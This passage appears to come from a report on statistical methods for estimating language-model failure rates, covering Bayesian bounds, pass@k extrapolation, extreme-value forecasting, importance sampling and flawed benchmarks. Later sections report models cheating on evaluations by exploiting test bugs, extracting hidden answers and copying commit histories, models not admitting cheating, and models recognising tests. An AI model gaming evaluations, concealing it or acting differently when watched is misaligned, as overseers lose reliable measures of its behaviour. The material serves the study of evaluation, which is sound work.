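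Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

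A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. To be as confident as before, engineers have to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. A developer who retrains a language model after finding a harmful answer is in a similar position, since this may change the model's answers to many other prompts.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet such extreme requirements for complex software.

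### The worst prior that fits a belief

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses other evidence without requiring a complete prior. An engineer may be able to justify the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", but not a full probability distribution over failure rates. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the result for the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

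Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineering goal. The claim is that the rate is at most p, which is a less demanding limit. When there are no failures, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but failures are as hard to observe as possible. After n trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

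θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that the cars are as safe as human drivers in the US in 2013, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. The table shows how many fatality-free miles are needed for 95% confidence. We added the 50% row and a column for a system with a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000.

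| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,270 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5,710 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million | 2,995 |

A strong belief cuts the required testing to about a quarter, while a weak one requires more testing than the classical bound. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the stated belief doesn't specify how likely such low rates are.

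The method requires much more driving when failures occur. After one observed fatality, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles requires 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference protects against a badly shaped prior, but not against overconfidence. An engineer who starts out 95% confident that the goal is met can claim 95% confidence without running any trials. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this prior confidence, θ, on how many similar systems proved as safe as intended after passing similar checks. Very few such records exist for language models, and we would be reluctant to accept a θ of 90% from a developer's judgement alone.

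The same approach can carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the claim in the table. If the engineers are 99% confident that a new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed, partly because the 90% belief about the engineering goal applied only to the first version.

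The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for a confidence bound gives results that are too optimistic for the expected failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in the future. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) deal with trials that may not be independent.

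### When some prompts are much riskier than others

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a user who gets a refusal can try again. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this chance, averaged over all prompts, *pass@k* because they first used it for tests where passing was desirable.

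Pass@k depends heavily on how p varies between prompts. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the expected share of prompts with no harmful answer after k attempts is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, this falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α). The next table compares two sets of prompts that both have an average rate of 1% per attempt. In one, every prompt has a rate of exactly 1%. In the other, the rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.

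| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with a harmful answer, equal rates | Prompts with a harmful answer, varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

When rates vary across prompts, repeated attempts help an attacker less on a typical prompt, because half of the prompts have rates below about 1 in 16,000. The danger comes from the roughly 2.4% of prompts with rates above 10%, which produce about 39% of all harmful answers. A test with 30 prompts has nearly an even chance of including none of these, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and share it.

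The value of α is hard to learn from a few attempts. If α were 0.3 and β were 29.7, the average would still be 1%. After five attempts per prompt, 4.6% of prompts would have produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.2% when α is 0.1. After 10,000 attempts, the figures would be 83% and 50%.

### Predicting many attempts from few

The simplest way to extrapolate pass@k is to calculate it for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less precise than others. A power law may also hold only for values of k larger than any in the data. In their experiments, the extended lines sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

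Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each prompt. They also give difficult prompts more samples by always sampling next from the prompts with the fewest successes. Their theory for a simpler estimator implies that prompts with a success rate of about 1 / (2k) are the most useful for predicting pass@k. To predict the result of 1,000 attempts, an evaluator should therefore concentrate on prompts that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. Prompts that succeed a quarter or three quarters of the time contribute almost nothing, because both are virtually certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

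They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each set had 100 to 200 prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt, so they could compare predictions with recorded results. With at most 10,000 samples in total, or fewer than 100 per prompt, they predicted pass@k for up to 10,000 attempts. Their predictions were the closest to the recorded results across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of other methods' error.

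It is less clear how much the choice of prompts contributed, because Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate its effect in the real data. In simulations, choosing prompts helped most when there were many easy prompts and a few very hard ones. One simulation used a success rate of 30% on half of the prompts and zero on the rest. When every prompt was sampled equally, the evaluator could not tell impossible prompts from hard ones, and predicted too many eventual successes.

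Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can describe, for example, a group of easy tasks and a group of hard ones. They choose the number of distributions using a standard criterion that penalises complexity. They can then use the same fit to calculate several quantities for any k, including the average of pass@1 to pass@k and the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters when a system has to behave safely every time.

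The data cover 104 model-benchmark combinations, with 80 trials per task. The table shows the mean error for these two quantities at k = 60, in percentage points, when the methods used only five trials per task. The simple method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate, so it estimates a zero chance of ever solving a task that had no successes in five trials.

| Benchmarks | Tasks | Simple method | Beta mixture |
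|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30 to 53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

On the graduate-level questions, the criterion selected a single Beta distribution every time, so the improvement did not come from the mixture. With ten trials per task, the mean error in the estimated probability of 60 successes in a row fell from 12.0 points with the simple method to 4.9 with the mixture. Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct estimate when the number of trials is at least k.

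They also calculated 95% intervals for 20 models on a set of 30 mathematics problems. With five trials per problem, every interval contained that model's 80-trial result, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. This was an easy test because the intervals allow for variation in the choice of problems, while the 80-trial results came from the same 30 problems.

Neither study has enough trials to estimate the rates that matter most for safety. Eighty trials per task provide little information about rates far below 1%, and even 10,000 provide little about rates below 1 in 10,000.

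### Extrapolating from the highest observed risks

With billions of queries, evaluators may care most about the few queries with the highest risk. *Extreme value theory* describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to the probability p that a query produces a given behaviour:

1. Estimate p for each query in the test set, either by repeated sampling or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
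2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line means that −ln p for the riskiest query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest query in 100 at 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 at 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and the forecasts are:

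| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

These forecasts are sensitive to the few highest values. If the figure for 1,000 queries were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.6% instead of 2.1%.

Jones and colleagues used an extreme-value method to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100 to 1,000. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with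 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but leaves out the same answer in other wordings. A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, though a model's answers may not show what it would do in an open-ended task.

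Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against further queries from the same generator, in numbers small enough to run. Neither they nor Kazdan and colleagues nor Tironi and colleagues compared any forecast with failures later recorded in real use. The accuracy of these methods for a real deployment with billions of queries is therefore unknown.

### Making rare failures more common

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common than in real use, then corrects for the change. If the input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the new distribution, each failure counts as p(x) / q(x) of a failure. The average over all sampled inputs is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, as long as q can produce every input that causes a failure.

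Suppose a system fails on 1 in a million inputs, and the new distribution makes all the failing inputs 10,000 times as common. About 100 of 10,000 draws will then fail, and each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000, or 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same precision.

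The main risk is that one kind of failure almost never appears in samples from the new distribution. If half of all failures are of this kind, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, with a narrow interval and no sign that anything is missing.

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared methods for estimating how often three very small models would choose a particular next token, for tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 model calls and measured the true rates using about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the models' internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

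Many of the raw estimates were zero, however, and before scoring them, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which an evaluator with a real system would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The best of the older activation methods avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

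Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into more common steps. For example, a 1 in a million event can be the last of six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them for the next step. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's, but their errors varied more from token to token, and a few estimates were far too low. The older method's upward bias made it the better choice for cases where underestimates do much more harm than overestimates, as they often do in safety work.

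More recent work estimates the probability of whole harmful answers to a given query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model whose activations have been pushed towards unsafe answers. With 1,000 samples per query, its estimates generally agreed with those from much larger ordinary samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* keeps the original model and gives more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome. These methods could supply the probabilities used in extreme-value forecasts, but each estimate applies to only one query.

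### Where the assumptions fail

The bound of 3 / n requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same prompt are not independent. Suppose the 300 trials without a failure were ten attempts at each of 30 prompts. If every prompt either always fails or never fails, the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Test prompts also have to resemble those in actual use. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real queries comes from a skilled attacker and has a 10% chance of causing a failure, while other queries never do. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, and a random sample of 300 queries has a 97% chance of containing no attacks. If attacks grow to 1% of queries, the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000 even though the system hasn't changed. It is safer to estimate the failure rate for attacks separately and then calculate the total for several assumed shares of attacks.

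Extrapolating from common events to rare ones assumes that the rare ones have no separate cause. Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries contains an unusual phrase that always makes the system fail. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not including the phrase, and the problem would then be undetectable from the ten riskiest queries in the set. The extreme-value forecast might put the risk of a failure in 100,000 queries at 2%, as in the earlier example, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would violate the assumption in a similar way.

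A deliberate search for inputs that cause failures can find some of these separate causes. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may also find failures too rare to occur in practice, and that it can miss others. After finding a failure, the evaluator still has to estimate how often users will encounter it.

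## When the costly tests are wrong

Every method so far treats some set of results as true, so any error in those results carries over into the estimate. Suppose a system solves 90% of tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers. The recorded success rate will settle at 81%, and more runs will only make that figure look more certain. With 16 recorded successes in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 58% to 92%, which still includes the true rate. With 810 in 1,000, the interval narrows to 78% to 83% and no longer includes it.

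Some graders also accept wrong answers, and the two kinds of error can cancel for one system but not for another. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a system that solves half of the tasks gets a recorded rate of 50%, but one that solves 90% gets 82%. A test that was accurate for older systems can therefore understate the success rate of newer ones. Evaluators can use trusted grades to correct the same kinds of error in automatic judges, but they can't do that here because the trusted grades themselves are wrong.

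### Faulty tasks

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that programmers fixed in public software projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. When progress on the benchmark slowed, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function by a specific name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

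OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those o3 failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. This selection would also rarely include a task whose tests accept a wrong fix, because such a task usually looks solved.

OpenAI also found errors that raise scores. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for 15 turns. For some tasks, every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, so all three had probably been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it identify a parameter the hidden tests required.

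If a share b of the tasks is flawed and a model's score is s, its success rate on the sound tasks lies between

(s − b) / (1 − b) and s / (1 − b)

with limits of 0% and 100%. The lower figure assumes that the model passed every flawed task, and the upper one that it passed none. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. With 16.4% of tasks flawed, it is compatible with anything from 77% to 97% on the others. If 31 of the passes were on flawed tasks, the rate on the others would be 89%.

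OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, which excludes any broken tasks the filter missed, and withdrew its recommendation.

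A model that never passed a broken task could not score above 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and the ranking organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. By the formula above, a score of 80.3% is compatible with 72% to 100% on the sound tasks.

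### Three estimates from the same runs

Sometimes the tasks are sound but evaluators can't agree on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

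| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solves tasks by permitted means. This can understate its skill, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model passes by any means, which is little evidence of programming skill if it copied the answer. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on comparable runs, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

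The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A rule that forgave cheating only on short tasks might give a figure below 11.3 hours, since failures on short tasks had lengthened the fitted horizon for Opus 4.6.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That conclusion is reasonable, but it comes mostly from prior evidence and very little from the new runs.

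AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Each undetected case counts as a success, so evaluators have to check what a model did rather than rely on its own account. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same tasks could face very different amounts of ambiguity.

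### Set-ups that are too weak

*Elicitation* means getting a system to show what it can do by choosing its prompts, tools, software and budget. A poor choice causes *under-elicitation*, a result below the system's real capability. AISI's lower token limits had this effect on cyber tasks, and test software can matter as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that treats every developer's models alike. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up.

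The neutral software gives a fairer comparison between developers. But an evaluator who used only the neutral result to judge whether any current system could solve these puzzles would have underestimated performance by 37 points. Costa notes that fixed budgets can also change how systems rank, because some gain more than others from extra computation.

These errors mostly understate what a model can do, since weak software rarely helps it succeed at tasks beyond its ability. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore try several set-ups and use the best. However, the best of several noisy results is too high on average. If five set-ups all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 20 runs, the highest observed rate will average about 63%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the best set-up and report only the new runs.

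Reproducing a published score first can reveal a faulty set-up. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety checked that it could reproduce OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4. It also fixed several faults in the test software that its early runs had exposed. But matching a developer's score on SWE-bench Pro doesn't reveal the broken tasks, because they affect both results.

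### When a system recognises the test

A system that infers it is being tested may not behave as it would in ordinary use. This is a particular problem for tests of propensity, which could then measure behaviour that occurs only in tests.

Testers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model wrote this about alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

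The fall from 43% to 16% may mean only that GPT-5.6 Sol mentions tests less often, not that it recognises fewer of them. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of runs but says so in only 16%. It misbehaves in 1% of the runs where it recognises the test and in 5% of the others. In real use it never suspects a test, so it misbehaves 5% of the time. The test would show a failure rate of 2.6%, about half the true rate. Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test would raise the estimate only to 2.9%.

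Comparing runs with and without such statements can also mislead, because scenarios that look artificial may differ in other ways, such as how strongly they tempt the model to misbehave. A better test is to make the same scenario more or less realistic and see whether behaviour changes. But if the model recognises every version as a test, this comparison can't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

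METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, partly by monitoring the model's use inside the company. It might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

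### Reporting a range

Evaluators who can't tell how to score some runs can report a range that covers every possibility. Suppose 20% of runs are uninterpretable, and the system fails in a share x of the rest. If none of the unclear runs was a failure, the overall failure rate is 0.8x. If all of them were, it is 0.8x + 0.2. Therefore

0.8x ≤ overall failure rate ≤ 0.8x + 0.2

With x = 5%, the range is 4% to 24%. An evaluator who dropped the unclear runs and reported 5% would be assuming that unclear runs fail as often as clear ones. That assumption is doubtful if failing can make a run hard to interpret.

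More runs do not narrow the 20-point range from 4% to 24%. The next table also allows for chance by using the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for 4% and the upper end of the interval for 24%.

| Runs | Range for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 27% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% to 25% |

Reading the records of unclear runs can save a lot of testing. If an expert can classify 10 of the 20 unclear runs in the set of 100 and finds 2 failures among them, the range becomes 6% to 16%, or 2.8% to 24% allowing for chance. The second range is about as narrow as the one from 10,000 runs with no review.

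An explicit assumption can narrow the range further. If the unclear runs fail at most three times as often as the others, the upper limit is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. Readers who doubt the assumption can still use 24%. The full range of 4% to 24% is enough for a developer who will add safeguards if the failure rate exceeds 1%. If the threshold were 10%, the evaluator would have to report that the test did not settle the question.

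Similar bounds apply to capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's cyber tests. If a model cheated in that share of its runs and solved 60% of the others by permitted means, its success rate without cheating would have been between 52% and 66%. If a grader wrongly rejects between 5% and 15% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a recorded success rate of 81% means a true rate between 85% and 95%.

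### What audits and second measurements can repair

An audit has to recheck passes as well as failures. Suppose a system passes 60% of tasks, and experts recheck random samples of its passes and failures. They find that 10% of the passes and 30% of the failures were graded wrongly. The corrected success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. If they had rechecked only the failures, as a developer might after a disappointing result, they would have reported 72%.

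Auditors also make mistakes. The engineers and AI agents that audited SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, or nearly 7% of the benchmark, so a corrected score needs its own margin of error. OpenAI says AI agents now make flaws much easier to find, which should at least make audits more common.

A second measurement helps only if its errors have different causes. Suppose a system solves 90% of tasks, and two graders each reject a tenth of its correct answers but never accept a wrong one. Either grader alone gives a score of 81%. If their errors are independent, counting an answer as correct when at least one grader accepts it raises the score to 89%. If both rely on the same faulty tests, they agree on every answer and the score stays at 81%.

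When two tests disagree, the evaluator knows that something is wrong but not which test is at fault. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have evidence that they measure what they are meant to. A weak correlation between two of them could mean that one or both are invalid, or that they are based on different but reasonable definitions of the same concept.

Evaluators should also decide before the runs how they will count cheating, refusals, crashes and exhausted budgets. METR's standard rule for cheating was already in place, so readers know that METR did not choose 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol after seeing the alternatives. A rule declared in advance can still be wrong for a reader's purpose, so we think METR was right to publish the results under the other two rules as well.

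### Faulty labels in training data

A learned predictor reproduces errors in its training labels. If the grader rejected a tenth of correct answers in every past test, even a perfectly trained predictor will forecast a score of 81% for a system that will solve 90% of the tasks. Checking the predictor on held-out tests won't reveal the problem, because those tests contain the same grading errors and the recorded score will also be 81%.

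Errors that affect only some tasks can also lead the predictor to learn false patterns. If graders often reject good answers to vaguely worded tasks, the predictor will learn that vague wording makes a task hard, and its forecasts will be too low for vaguely worded tests that are graded fairly. Memorised tasks have the opposite effect. If the predictor is trained on public benchmarks whose answers the models had already seen, its forecasts will be too high for a private benchmark.

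A few carefully graded runs may not be enough to correct the forecast. Suppose the predictor gives 81%, its errors on left-out tests suggest a concentration of κ = 30, and the system succeeds in 9 of 10 correctly graded new runs. The combined estimate is (24.3 + 9) / 40, or 83%. The evaluator would do better to recheck a sample of the old results first. If the sample shows that the grader rejected a tenth of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the corrected forecast is 0.81 / 0.9, or 90%.
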